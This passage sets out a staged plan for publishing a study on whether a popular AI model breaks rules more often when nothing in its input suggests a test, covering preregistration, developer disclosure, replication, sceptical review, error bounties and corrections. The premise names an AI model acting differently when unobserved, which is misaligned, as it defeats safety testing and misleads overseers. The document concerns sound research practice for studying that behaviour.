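Suppose a university team suspects that a popular AI model breaks rules more often when nothing in its input suggests a test. If so, standard safety tests understate how misaligned the model is. The team could release its work as follows.

| Week | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the argument as numbered premises, each with a probability and a result that would count against it | Judgement. Carlsmith's report is a good example, but nobody has tested the format |
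| 2–4 | Post a dated plan, then run the experiment and report every planned result | Evidence from psychology, though mostly for registered reports, which are stricter |
| 5 | Tell the developer at once if the results show a danger to users, and set a publication date | Judgement, based on practice in software security |
| 5–6 | Pay an outsider to rerun the code and test it with extreme inputs | Judgement, supported by the *AI 2027* bug |
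| 6–9 | Ask five reviewers, at least two of them sceptics, for written comments and probabilities | Evidence that reviewers catch some errors and miss many; judgement about whom to ask |
| 10 | Publish the paper, reviews, data and code, and show anything dangerous to an outside evaluator | Evidence from many cases that critics use open data; judgement about what to withhold |
| 10–14 | Pay for specific errors, with an outside judge | Judgement. Contests attract entries, but nobody has measured their effect on quality |
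| 15 | Correct the paper, then take it to the press, with any policy proposal in a separate document | Judgement, supported by several of the historical disputes |
| 15 onwards | Keep the reward open, and list corrections on the same page as the public statement | Evidence that readers rarely find criticism published elsewhere |

The team should choose sceptics who disagree with different premises. A reviewer who doubts that models have goals may ask for different control conditions from one who thinks the developer could easily fix the problem. When the team contacts journalists, it should encourage them to call these reviewers. The embargo on Séralini's maize study prevented journalists from consulting outside scientists.

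If a critic shows in week 12 that half of the rule-breaking came from an ambiguous instruction, the team can halve its estimate before a newspaper has printed the old one. Some critics will hear of the work only after week 15, as titotal did with *AI 2027*, so the reward has to stay open after the public statement. If one of them finds another serious mistake, the team should send the correction to every journalist who covered the original result.
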